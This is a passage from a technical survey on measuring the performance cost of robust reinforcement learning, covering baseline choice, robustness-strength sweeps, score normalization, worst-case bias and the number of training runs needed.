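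These controls make undertraining an unlikely explanation for the robust agent's advantage in the two tasks that had them. They are weaker evidence about how much performance robustness sacrifices in the nominal environment. The robust agent was competitive with the standard one there on those two tasks, but training for extra episodes does not replace a separate search over the standard agent's settings. Domain randomization performed poorly in this comparison, but DR-SAC's later results on Hopper showed that it does not always do so.

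### When the standard algorithm is already robust

SAC is an awkward choice of standard policy because its training objective already encourages some robustness. Its bonus for varied actions makes it a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which has this objective:

max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + τ H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

Here H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the policy's action is, and τ is a temperature that sets the size of the bonus. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine proved that optimizing this objective solves some robust problems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as equivalent to preparing for the worst case over a set of altered rewards, with the temperature determining how large the set is.

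We can see why from a single decision in which an opponent chooses probabilities q(a) over the actions, changing each reward from r(a) to r(a) − τ log q(a). The opponent minimizes the policy's expected reward by copying the policy, q = π, because that adds the least to the rewards of the actions the policy takes most often. The policy's expected reward is then its original expected reward plus τH(π), the maximum-entropy objective for one step.

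Suppose the two available actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, and τ is 0.5. The best policy under this objective takes the better action about 55% of the time and has an expected nominal reward of 0.955, compared with 1 for an ordinary reward-maximising policy. Maximum-entropy training therefore lowers expected nominal reward by 0.045, and a comparison that uses SAC as the standard policy would leave out this loss.

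The entropy bonus differs between baselines. RobustRLlib's SAC adjusts its temperature automatically, so nobody chose how much robustness it should have. Its PPO has no entropy bonus in the tests behind the headline scores and a small fixed one on the humanoid and drawer tasks. RRLS compares its methods with TD3, which has no entropy bonus.

How well SAC does under changed physics varies by task. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, compared plain SAC with five modified versions. The most successful, Adv-USR, penalises value estimates that are sensitive to changes in the physics. All six trained in the nominal environment only. The scores here are returns averaged over the range of each altered quantity and then over the four quantities tested on each task:

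| Task | Plain SAC | Adv-USR | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 367 | 403 | 36 |
| Two-legged robot standing | 664 | 647 | −16 |
| Four-legged robot walking | 581 | 732 | 151 |

On the standing task, plain SAC was about as good as the best robust version, and the difference is well within the uncertainty in the scores. On the four-legged robot, it had the worst average rank of the six. The same team then tested SAC and Adv-USR policies on a real four-legged robot. Both had learned nearly optimal behaviour in simulation, but on the real robot SAC failed to stand up and hardly moved its legs when it was supposed to walk. Adv-USR stood successfully and walked with difficulty. SAC's entropy bonus was therefore no substitute for explicit robust training there, but plain SAC is still a baseline that a new robust method should beat.

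### Comparing methods at equal robustness

Robust methods also have a setting for how robust the policy should be, such as the size of the uncertainty set, the adversary's force or the weight on a penalty. Studies often test only one value, which gives one combination of nominal and worst-case return. One method can then appear to lose more nominal return than another only because it was set to provide more protection.

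Suppose a standard policy has a nominal return of 100 and two robust methods, A and B, give these results at three strengths:

| Worst-case return | Nominal return, method A | Nominal return, method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 92 | 95 |
| 60 | 85 | 90 |
| 70 | 74 | 84 |

If A's default setting is the weakest and B's is the strongest, a study that uses the defaults will report that A lowers nominal return by 8 and B by 16, even though B gives up less nominal return at every level of worst-case return. Plotting nominal return against worst-case return at several strengths would show this, as well as any case where neither method is better throughout. The worst-case returns have to come from the same tests, with equally thorough attacks on both methods.

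A sweep of this kind appears in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), which trains several agents that share an environment. Its training radius sets how far the environment's transition probabilities may differ from nominal, and a radius of zero is standard training:

| Training radius | Return, nominal | Return, shift of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
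| 0 | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.214 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.254 |

At either positive radius, the nominal loss is between 4% and 10% of the standard return. The smaller radius raises the return under the shift almost sixfold, and doubling the radius adds much less. Someone who tested only a radius of 0.1 would have found nearly the whole nominal loss but missed some of the benefit. At that radius, the robust policy has the higher average return once the shift affects somewhere between 8% and 17% of uses. These results come from one environment, so the curve may have a different shape in others.

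The best strength also depends on the test. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried radii from 1 to 50 on Hopper. A small radius was enough when the test noise was low, but more noise required a larger one. RobustRLlib includes ROMB, an adaptation of this method, among its three generative-model methods and uses the same settings for all six tasks. Poor settings, rather than the limits of the approach, may therefore partly explain why that family's paired gain is small.

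Part of the performance loss seen at high robustness strength can come from difficult training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) found that large fixed uncertainty sets made policies too cautious and training unstable. Its method starts with a small set and enlarges it as the agent improves. This raised returns under perturbation by an average of 24.1% compared with fixed sets and simpler schedules. If a gradual schedule reaches the same final strength with a better policy, the loss under the fixed set came partly from training.

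Satheesh and colleagues also derive the "marginal cost of robustness", the rate at which a policy's guaranteed return falls as the uncertainty set grows. This differs from the nominal cost because, for a fixed policy, enlarging the set lowers the guaranteed return but leaves the nominal return unchanged.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) showed the effect of adjusting the strength setting well before these studies. Larger random changes to the control signal during training increased both the margin before a simple control system became unstable and the system's running cost. The researchers repeated training 20 times at each level, which let them plot both effects.

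Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build the idea of a fixed level of robustness into training. Earlier methods add a robustness penalty with a constant weight λ, which researchers usually choose by trying several values. Their alternative is to choose a minimum worst-case return d and solve

max over π of J(π, P₀), subject to worst-case return ≥ d

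The algorithm raises λ when the policy falls below the required level and lowers λ when the policy meets that level. Researchers could give every method the same d to compare how much nominal return each one loses, but they would still need to attack the trained policies first. The algorithm estimates the worst case from mathematical bounds, so two policies trained for the same d may differ in robustness.

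## How can the summary score hide or exaggerate a loss?

A study with well-matched training and sensible tests still produces thousands of returns, which researchers have to reduce to a few numbers. They choose a comparison policy, a unit of measurement and a way to combine environments, and decide whether to report the nominal environment separately. These choices can change the size of a reported loss and sometimes its sign. The RRLS results for TD3, domain randomization and M2TD3 show several of these effects in one data set.

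### One set of returns, two verdicts

Zouitine and colleagues trained each method on five robots for five million steps, with ten seeds. Three physical parameters varied on each robot, such as friction and two masses. In the code from SuReLI, the default test set divides each parameter's range into ten, which gives a uniform mesh of 1,000 environments. Each policy ran for five episodes in every environment. These are the average returns over the mesh:

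| Robot | TD3 | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | M2TD3 against TD3 | M2TD3 against domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 | +114% | −26% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 | +70% | −35% |
| Hopper | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 | +63% | −29% |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 | +9% | −1% |
| Walker | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 | +45% | −7% |

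On every robot, M2TD3's average score is higher than TD3's and lower than domain randomization's, although on the last two robots the gap to domain randomization is smaller than the spread between training runs. Zouitine and colleagues conclude that M2TD3 improves the worst case "while preserving the average score". That is true only relative to TD3, which was trained in a single environment and could not be expected to do well across the mesh. Domain randomization's results show that a much higher average was possible, so apart from sampling error, M2TD3 fell at least 26% short of the best achievable average on Ant and at least 35% short on HalfCheetah.

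Which reference is appropriate depends on the decision. A team that currently trains only in the nominal environment would gain average return on this mesh by switching to M2TD3. A team that already randomizes its simulator would lose some, and would want to know what it gets in exchange:

| Robot | Average return lost by switching from domain randomization to M2TD3 | Worst-case return gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
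| Ant | 1,920 | 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,170 | −180 |
| Hopper | 495 | 29 |
| HumanoidStandup | 1,340 | 7,010 |
| Walker | 300 | 900 |

The exchange looks reasonable on Ant and poor on Hopper, and on HalfCheetah M2TD3 is behind on both measures.

A single figure for all five robots hides this variation, and that figure depends on how researchers calculate it. If they average the raw returns first, M2TD3's loss relative to domain randomization is 5%, because HumanoidStandup supplies 85% of the total and shows almost no loss. If they average the five percentage losses instead, the loss is 20%. Percentages also stop making sense when returns are negative or close to zero, as on Ant, where TD3's worst-case return is −124 and M2TD3's is 2,323. Researchers therefore usually convert returns to a common scale before averaging them.

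### Scores relative to another method

RRLS converts a return v to this score:

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3 always scores 0. M2TD3 scores 1 if it beats TD3 and −1 if it does worse. The denominator is an absolute value, so a higher return always gets a higher score. When M2TD3 beats TD3, a method that scores 2 has improved on TD3 by twice as much as M2TD3 did.

The score does not show how large M2TD3's improvement was. On Hopper, the worst-case return is 69 for TD3 and 274 for M2TD3, so the step from 0 to 1 is about 204 points of return. Chen and colleagues use 3,234 as the return of an expert Hopper policy, and M2TD3's worst case is about 8% of that. Domain randomization trails M2TD3 by only 29 points on this robot, less than 1% of the expert return, but its score of 0.86 makes this look like a clear shortfall. The comparison with the expert return is only rough because environment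 versions differ. The expert figure comes from D4RL, an older public collection of training data. RobustRLlib applies it to a newer version of Hopper, and RRLS uses its own modified Hopper.

A task with a small denominator can also dominate an average over tasks. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses the same formula to evaluate IWOCS, a method that trains a series of ordinary SAC policies, each for the worst environment found so far, and switches to whichever predicts the lowest return. Its best version has an average worst-case score of 2.04 over 11 tasks, which the paper describes as a 2.04-fold improvement over M2TD3. Much of that average comes from two Hopper tasks, with scores of 6.52 and 4.94. The other nine tasks average 1.22, and the median of all 11 is 1.18. IWOCS still did better than M2TD3 on most tasks, but usually by much less than the average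 suggests.

Those Hopper scores also show that a score of 1 can be far below what is achievable. Domain randomization scored 0.87 and 0.73 on the same two tasks, close to the target if M2TD3 sets it but only about a seventh of what IWOCS reached. (IWOCS builds on SAC and the others on TD3, so some of its lead may come from the base algorithm.)

In *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024), the average hides losses on most robots. A variant called Oracle M2TD3 has a mean worst-case score of 1.31, apparently an improvement on M2TD3's score of 1. But it scores 3.9 on the humanoid and only 1.02 on Ant, 0.97 on Hopper, 0.34 on HalfCheetah and 0.3 on the walker. Without the humanoid, its mean is 0.66. The humanoid's unit, M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3, is also poorly measured. In RRLS, that lead is about 7,300 points, while the spread between training runs is about 16,600 for TD3 and 24,300 for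 M2TD3.

Another variant in the same paper, TC-M2TD3, scores −0.06 on Ant in the worst case, which is no better than standard training. Its average-case score on Ant is 1.6, well ahead of M2TD3 and close to domain randomization's 1.65 in RRLS. Across all five robots, its mean score is 1.02 for the worst case and 2.91 for the average case, so reporting only worst cases would make it look about equal to M2TD3 and hide a large gain in average return.

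### Fixed anchors

RobustRLlib avoids a unit that depends on one robust method's success. It gives each task a fixed lower and upper reference return, called anchors:

score = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

For Hopper, HalfCheetah and the walker, the lower anchor is the return of a random policy and the upper anchor that of an expert. The anchors are −20 and 3,234 for Hopper, −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, and 2 and 4,592 for the walker. Applying them to the RRLS results, with the same caution about versions, gives another view of the average return that M2TD3 loses to domain randomization:

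| Robot | Loss in raw return | Loss in units of M2TD3's lead over TD3 | Loss on the fixed 100-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,170 | 1.31 | 17 |
| Hopper | 495 | 1.08 | 15 |
| Walker | 300 | 0.22 | 7 |

Within one task, both formulas only shift and stretch the scale, so neither changes which policy scores higher. The choice between them matters when a study averages over tasks, because a task with a smaller denominator gets more weight. For worst-case returns, one RRLS unit equals about 6 points of the fixed scale on Hopper, 21 on HalfCheetah and 46 on the walker. Averaging RRLS scores therefore gives a fixed-scale point on Hopper about seven times the weight of one on the walker.

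Fixed anchors can also mislead, because a score of 100 means different things on different tasks. It means expert performance on the walking robots, the nominal return of IQL (the standard offline method) on the lunar landing task, and the nominal return of PPO on the pushing arm and the humanoid. On the car-racing game, it means reaching 900, the threshold at which the game counts as solved. A score of 80 can therefore mean a shortfall from an expert or from an ordinary trained policy. If that ordinary policy was weak, a robust policy could score above 100 and still earn less than the best standard policy.

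The order of averaging also gives some settings more weight than others. Chen and colleagues average the settings for each physical factor, then the factors within a task, then the tasks. Hopper has three factors with eight settings each, and the reaching arm has two factors with four each, so one setting for the arm counts three times as much as one for Hopper. This prevents tasks with many settings from dominating, but the headline score is therefore not a simple average over the 220 settings.

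### Where is the nominal return?

The RRLS results tables omit nominal returns, and neither normalisation can recover them, so the loss in nominal performance remains unknown. Even if the mesh included the nominal environment, it would be one of 1,000 environments, so a 1,000-point loss there would lower a policy's average by only one point.

Another RRLS result suggests how much this omission may hide. NR-MDP, a 2019 method by Tessler and colleagues, trains with nominal physics while an adversary interferes with the robot's actions. Against that adversary, NR-MDP's Hopper policy scored 3,140, close to the expert anchor, but its average over the mesh was 340. On HalfCheetah, the two figures were 10,990 and 1,389. Because the adversary tries to lower the return, the nominal returns were probably at least as high as the scores against it. Someone who saw only the mesh averages would think these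 policies had barely learned their tasks.

*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) reports nominal returns for some of these methods, all trained for 1.5 million steps and tested in the default environment. On Hopper, M2TD3 earned 362, domain-randomized PPO 2,316 and plain PPO 2,999. M2TD3's low return is weak evidence of a large nominal loss, because there is no TD3 result to compare it with and M2TD3 trained for more than three times as long in RRLS. The two versions of PPO are better matched. Randomization lowered nominal return by 683 on Hopper but raised it by 21 on HalfCheetah and 491 on the walker. With standard errors of roughly 350 to 590, these figures do not establish whether randomization lowers or raises nominal return.

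The same study introduces AD-RRL, which trains a policy on unfavourable sequences of events generated by a learned model. AD-RRL had or tied for the highest nominal return on four of five tasks, and Foffano and colleagues conclude that it does not sacrifice nominal performance. The closest comparison is with PolyGRAD, the non-robust method that AD-RRL extends. AD-RRL's nominal return was 67 lower on Hopper, 247 higher on HalfCheetah and 868 higher on the walker. The gains suggest that PolyGRAD had not reached its best nominal return, so it is unclear whether a fully trained version would still be behind. The pole-balancing task cannot show a loss between any of the four methods that reached its maximum score of 1,000.

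*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual metric as performance in "the original (deployment) environment". If this means the undisturbed environment, the score measures nominal return directly but leaves out the benefit under perturbation, so a robust policy could appear to lose return without any benefit. The wording is ambiguous, however, because both of the paper's main test procedures keep the disturbance on during testing, and one also has it on during training.

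That second procedure can make a nominal loss look like a gain. Gu and colleagues found that PCRPO, a method for learning under safety constraints, performed better with disturbances than without them, and they suggest that disturbances during training may improve performance. But the two scores come from different policies in different environments. If P₁ is the disturbed environment, then

J(π_rob, P₁) − J(π_std, P₀) = [ J(π_rob, P₁) − J(π_rob, P₀) ] − nominal cost

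The term in brackets is the effect of the disturbance on the robust policy. It is usually negative, but some disturbances make a task easier, and a large enough positive effect would hide a loss in nominal performance. Testing both policies without the disturbance would separate that loss from the disturbance's effect.

### Between the average and the minimum

Researchers do not have to choose between the average and the single worst result. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the minimum as α approaches 0. For the two return curves from the discussion of ranges, with mass spread evenly over 1 ± 0.2, the robust policy's lead over the standard one is

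12 − 16α

The robust policy leads by 10.4 points over the worst tenth of environments and by 4 over the worst half, but trails by 4 over all of them. The lead disappears when α is 0.75. A study that uses CVaR should report it at several values of α, or at least fix one before seeing the results. It should also state what it counts as an outcome. Here each environment is one outcome, but Foffano and colleagues apply CVaR to the returns of individual episodes, which vary by chance even in the same environment.

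The minimum also tends to pick out unlucky measurements. Suppose a policy's true return is 1,000 in each of 1,000 environments, and the returns of single episodes are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 200. With five episodes per environment, the lowest measured average will typically be about 710. A steadier policy with the same true return but a standard deviation of 50 will typically show a minimum of about 930. The steadier policy then appears about 220 better in the worst case, although both policies have the same true return everywhere. Running new episodes in the environment with the lowest score, and reporting only those, removes most of this bias.

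### Failures that return does not count

All of these scores summarise return, so they can miss failures that the reward does not penalise. On RobustRLlib's drawer task, the domain-randomized version of PPO (DR-PPO) matched SPiDR-PPO's 99.6% success rate. However, SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint strain budget in 84% of episodes, while DR-PPO never did. If success required both opening the drawer and staying within the budget, DR-PPO would score 0% and SPiDR-PPO about 84%.

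SPiDR-PPO trained with that budget as a constraint and DR-PPO did not, so the result does not show that randomization itself strains the arm. Testing whether it does would require comparing DR-PPO with plain PPO, which also trained without the constraint.

Return can hide a failure even when the failure ends the episode. A robot that earns 2 points a second and falls after 12 seconds collects 24, while one that earns 1 point a second and stays up for the full 20 seconds collects 20. Something similar may explain why the two humanoid policies with the highest returns in RobustRLlib survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. The evidence is indirect because the return and survival figures come from separate tests. Reporting both return and survival for each condition would show whether the high returns came from episodes that ended in a fall.

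## How many training runs are needed to measure the cost?

Two policies trained with the same method, environment and settings can earn very different returns. A study that trains each method only a few times may therefore attribute a loss to robustness when it was just bad luck, or miss a real loss.

### Why runs differ

Patterson and colleagues give two main reasons why runs differ. Each policy's neural network starts from random weights, and each policy learns from its own stream of experience, which depends on chance events and on the actions it tries. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even fixing the seed may not make a run repeatable, because graphics processors and machine-learning software can add randomness.

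Test episodes measure a different kind of variation. Once training ends the policy no longer changes, so further episodes show only how its return varies with the starting position and other chance events. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the true return between trained policies, and σ_ep the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With n runs and k test episodes for each, the standard error of the average return is

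√( σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nk) )

Suppose the standard deviations across training runs and across episodes are both 20% of the mean. Testing one policy for 100 episodes gives a standard error of 20.1%, while testing five separately trained policies for 20 episodes each gives 9.2%. Testing each of the five for 1,000 episodes lowers the error only to 8.9%.

Small studies can also miss rare failures. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on a simple task called PuddleWorld, about 5% of runs ended with far worse performance than the rest. A study with ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, and a study with five runs would include none 77% of the time. A study that misses them overestimates the average and underestimates the spread. In this case, about 30 runs were enough for an accurate average. If a robust method occasionally fails to train at all, most small studies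 will make it look better than it is.

### The number of runs for a given cost

If each method gets n runs and returns vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). With σ at 20% of the mean return and five runs per method, the standard error is 12.6% of the mean. A 95% interval extends about 29 percentage points either way, so a measured loss of 10% would be compatible with anything from a 19% gain to a 39% loss.

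The number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference Δ is

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / Δ²

Here z₁ depends on the false alarm rate the researchers accept, and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so n is about 15.7(σ/Δ)².

| True cost | Runs per method, spread of 20% | Runs per method, spread of 10% |
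| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 251 | 63 |
| 10% | 63 | 16 |
| 20% | 16 | 4 |

Detecting a cost half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest entries are slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for post-training, uses the same formula. At its measured spread of about 5 percentage points, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. It warns that σ must be the spread between training runs, since any other standard deviation gives a meaningless answer.

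The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that both methods have the same spread, that the averages are roughly normally distributed, and that the researchers fixed n in advance and make only one comparison. If the spreads differ, the sum of the two variances replaces 2σ². If a study compares five robust methods with one standard method, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by five, which raises the required number of runs per method from 251 to 374.

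A study with too few runs can hide or exaggerate a cost. With five runs per method, a spread of 20% and a true cost of 5%, a test would find a significant difference only about 6% of the time. A measured difference would typically have to be at least 29%, nearly six times the true cost, to be significant. About one in six significant differences would have the wrong sign and look like a gain.

A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that robustness has no cost, as Agarwal and colleagues caution for comparisons in general. To support the claim that the cost is below 5%, the whole 95% interval for the cost has to lie below 5%. If the true cost is zero, a study needs about 250 runs per method to have an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

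Pairing runs can reduce the number needed. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If the paired returns have a correlation of ρ, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would cut 251 to 126. They also suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment. If the agent and environment share one seed, a larger network uses more random numbers during setup, so the two agents start in different states. An adversary's network would cause the same problem. Over millions of steps the two policies' experiences will diverge anyway, so researchers should measure the correlation before relying on it.

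Testing on several tasks also reduces the number of runs needed on each, if the goal is to measure the average cost across tasks. With six equally noisy tasks, about 42 runs on each would detect an average cost of 5%. But that average could combine a 30% loss on one task with no loss on the other five, and 42 runs would be far too few to detect a 5% cost on any single task.

### Testing the RRLS results

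Zouitine and colleagues report standard deviations over ten training runs, which is what a two-sample test needs. Welch's version of the test, which allows unequal spreads, divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

For the worst case on HalfCheetah, domain randomization scored 2,211 with a standard deviation of 916, and M2TD3 scored 2,032 with a standard deviation of 410. The difference is about 180, with a standard error of 317, so t is about 0.6. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 509 in M2TD3's favour to 868 in domain randomization's. Zouitine and colleagues rightly call the difference non-significant. If the true difference were 180, detecting it with 80% power would take about 245 runs per method.

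In average performance on Ant, domain randomization scored 7,501 (standard deviation 143) and M2TD3 scored 5,577 (standard deviation 317). The difference of 1,923 has a standard error of 110, so t is about 17. Ten runs were more than enough to establish this loss, and the interval of 1,685 to 2,162 is narrow enough to estimate its size well.

The same calculation for all five robots gives these values of t, where anything beyond about 2.2 is significant at the 5% level:

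| Robot | t for average return lost by M2TD3 | t for worst-case return gained by M2TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 17.5 | 9.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.6 | −0.6 |
| Hopper | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Walker | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The data show that M2TD3 has a lower average return than domain randomization on three robots and a higher worst-case return on one. All four results survive a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, which raises the threshold to about 3.4. The other gains may still be real. On the walker, M2TD3's worst-case lead of 896 has an interval from −146 to 1,938, which includes both no gain and a very large one. Worst-case returns vary more between runs than average returns on most of these robots, so a study with the same number of runs for each is more likely to establish the loss in average return than the gain in worst-case return.

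### The lowest of many noisy scores

Worst-case returns have a second statistical problem, the downward bias of a minimum over noisy scores that came up in the discussion of summary scores. If a policy has the same true return μ in N environments, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the expected minimum is

μ − c·s

where c is about 1.5 for 10 environments, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. A finer test grid therefore lowers the reported worst case even if the policy is equally good everywhere.

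Because the bias favours steadier policies, it can even reverse a ranking. Suppose policy A truly earns 1,000 in every environment and policy B earns 950, but the standard error in each environment is 40 for A and 10 for B:

| Environments tested | Expected minimum, policy A | Expected minimum, policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 |
| 10 | 938 | 935 |
| 100 | 900 | 925 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 918 |

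Policy A is better in every environment, yet B looks better in the worst case on a large grid.

Robust policies are sometimes much steadier than standard ones. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported that scores on Hopper without an attack had a standard deviation between episodes of 542 for a PPO policy and 2 for an SA-PPO policy. If a study tested two such policies in ten equally hard environments for 50 episodes each, the bias alone would give SA-PPO a worst-case advantage of about 118. In practice, environments differ in difficulty, which reduces the bias because fewer of them are likely to have the lowest score. If one environment is far harder than the others, the bias almost disappears.

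If a study takes each policy's minimum score and then averages the minimums, more training runs do not remove the bias, because each minimum is biased low. Running four times as many episodes halves both the error and the bias. Again, it takes less compute to run fresh episodes only in the lowest-scoring environment. The fresh score is unbiased for that environment, but it tends to be somewhat above the true minimum because another environment may be the true lowest. It is useful to report both the original minimum and the fresh score, because on average the true minimum lies between them.

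Tuning creates the opposite bias. If a team tries 30 equally good settings with three runs each, and returns vary by 20% between runs, the best setting will look about 24% better than it is. That is enough to hide a substantial nominal cost if the team tunes only the robust method this way. Patterson and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to choose the setting on one group of seeds and report its score on another. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), a study of learning from recorded data, tuned on seeds 0 to 3 and ran its final tests on seeds 10 and above. Even with separate seeds, the team may pick the wrong setting, so the reported score can underestimate the method's best performance.

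### One run chosen from 21

The early papers on false sensor readings trained many policies, but their main tables show little of the variation between those policies. In the 2021 ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each combination of method and robot, attacked them all, and reported results for the agent with median robustness. The plus-or-minus figures beside the scores are standard deviations over 50 test episodes of that one agent.

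These figures therefore cannot show whether another training run would give a similar result. The 2020 and 2021 papers each report a PPO policy for the walker, with nominal returns of 4,620 and 4,472. The plus-or-minus figure was 38 for one policy and 635 for the other, although both used the same base algorithm.

Choosing the median agent is far better than choosing the best one, and it summarizes robustness fairly. If robustness has a standard deviation of 20% across runs, the median of 21 runs has a standard error of about 5.5%. The nominal return in the same row is much less certain, because it comes from the one agent with median robustness. If nominal return also has a standard deviation of 20% and is unrelated to robustness across runs, that agent's nominal return is as variable as a single random run. The difference in nominal return between two methods then has a standard error of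 28%, compared with 6% if the paper had averaged all 21 agents for each method.

On Ant, ATLA's nominal return was 328 (about 6%) below PPO's. With only one agent per method, a difference that small is weak evidence that ATLA lowers nominal return on this robot. ATLA's lead of more than 4,600 under the learned adversary is much stronger evidence of a benefit.

In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also repeated training at least 15 times for PPO and SA-PPO, and drew box plots of the nominal return and the lowest return under attack. These are better evidence about the methods than the main table because they show the median and quartiles over training runs. The plots support the claim that SA-PPO usually improves robustness.

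### Bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual in deep reinforcement learning, and that many papers compared averages or medians with no measure of uncertainty. Their main recommendation was to report an interval from a stratified bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the runs a study already has. To apply it to the cost of robustness:

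1. For each task and each method, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate each method's summary score over all tasks from the drawn runs, and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat both steps thousands of times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences as a 95% interval.

A stratified bootstrap resamples separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. It has to resample whole training runs, because treating 20 episodes of one policy as 20 independent results would make the confidence interval far too narrow. If the methods share seeds, it should resample runs in pairs matched by seed.

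Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are very few runs. With three runs on one task, 1 in 27 resamples consists of the lowest run three times, and another 1 in 27 consists of the highest run three times. Each share is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so the interval for the average stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If returns are symmetrically distributed, all three runs fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. Combining tasks helps. On Atari 100k, a set of 26 games with short training, Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

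They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs than the median for the same precision, but in a robustness study it can hide failed training. Suppose 4 of 20 robust runs collapse to a return of 0 and the other 16 earn 95, while every standard run earns 100. The cost of robustness is then 24 by the ordinary average but only 5 by the interquartile mean. Patterson and colleagues object to dropping failures for this reason. They consider the measure most useful across large collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible tasks would otherwise dominate the average.

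### Can researchers afford enough runs?

Both guides recommend more runs than most studies use. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues needed 50 to 100 runs to get a reasonably precise median score. They considered that too much computation for most projects, and designed their tools to extract as much information as possible from a handful of runs. Patterson and colleagues say that five runs are almost never enough to support a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

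Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that better statistics can solve the problem. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times per combination, to learn the true averages almost exactly. They then simulated studies with 10 to 1,000 runs. Bootstrap intervals became reliable at 10 to 100 runs, depending on how they weighted the tasks. With equal weights and 100 runs, the average interval was still 0.15 wide on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

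This result looks less favourable to the bootstrap than the Atari result, but the two tests differ. Jordan and colleagues used the mean instead of the median or interquartile mean, and corrected for many comparisons at once. The correction depends on the extreme percentiles of the resampled scores, which are hard to estimate well from a few runs. Comparing one robust method with one standard method on a fixed set of tasks is easier than ranking eight algorithms.

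Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should not be the only evidence for a method. They want more experiments designed to explain how a method works. Of the non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 35% included such experiments, while 91% included benchmarks. A good example for the cost of robustness is a small problem with a known exact solution, where researchers can separate the real cost from how far each policy falls short of that solution, although they can't use it to measure the cost on a walking robot.

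Whether it is practical to do enough runs depends on the task. Chen and colleagues report that training SAC on the walker takes 1.6 hours. At that rate, 251 runs each of SAC and an equally fast robust method would take about 800 hours, or 33 days on one machine. A laboratory with a computing cluster could manage that for one robot, but each additional method would add about 400 hours.

The number of training runs still varies widely across recent studies. Chen and colleagues used five training seeds in RobustRLlib. *ReBRAC-v2* used five or ten in its final tests, depending on the benchmark. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) used 50 paired seeds, with small agents that need little compute to train. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to act as agents, bases each main result on one run and some additional results on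 two.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how the number of runs affects uncertainty by training with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the uncertainty interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, the order of the methods was still unclear for most of training. The paper describes the benefit of using more than five seeds as small on most tasks, though its main results use ten. Five seeds may be reasonable for finding large differences between methods, but an interval of 22% is far too wide to measure a cost of 5%.

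On two of the CRAX tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs had similar results by chance and the next 17 differed from them. A narrow interval from very few runs can therefore also be due to luck. Researchers who use a small pilot to plan a study should allow for a much larger spread than the pilot showed.

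## Why did robust adversarial training look free in 2017 and costly in 2024?

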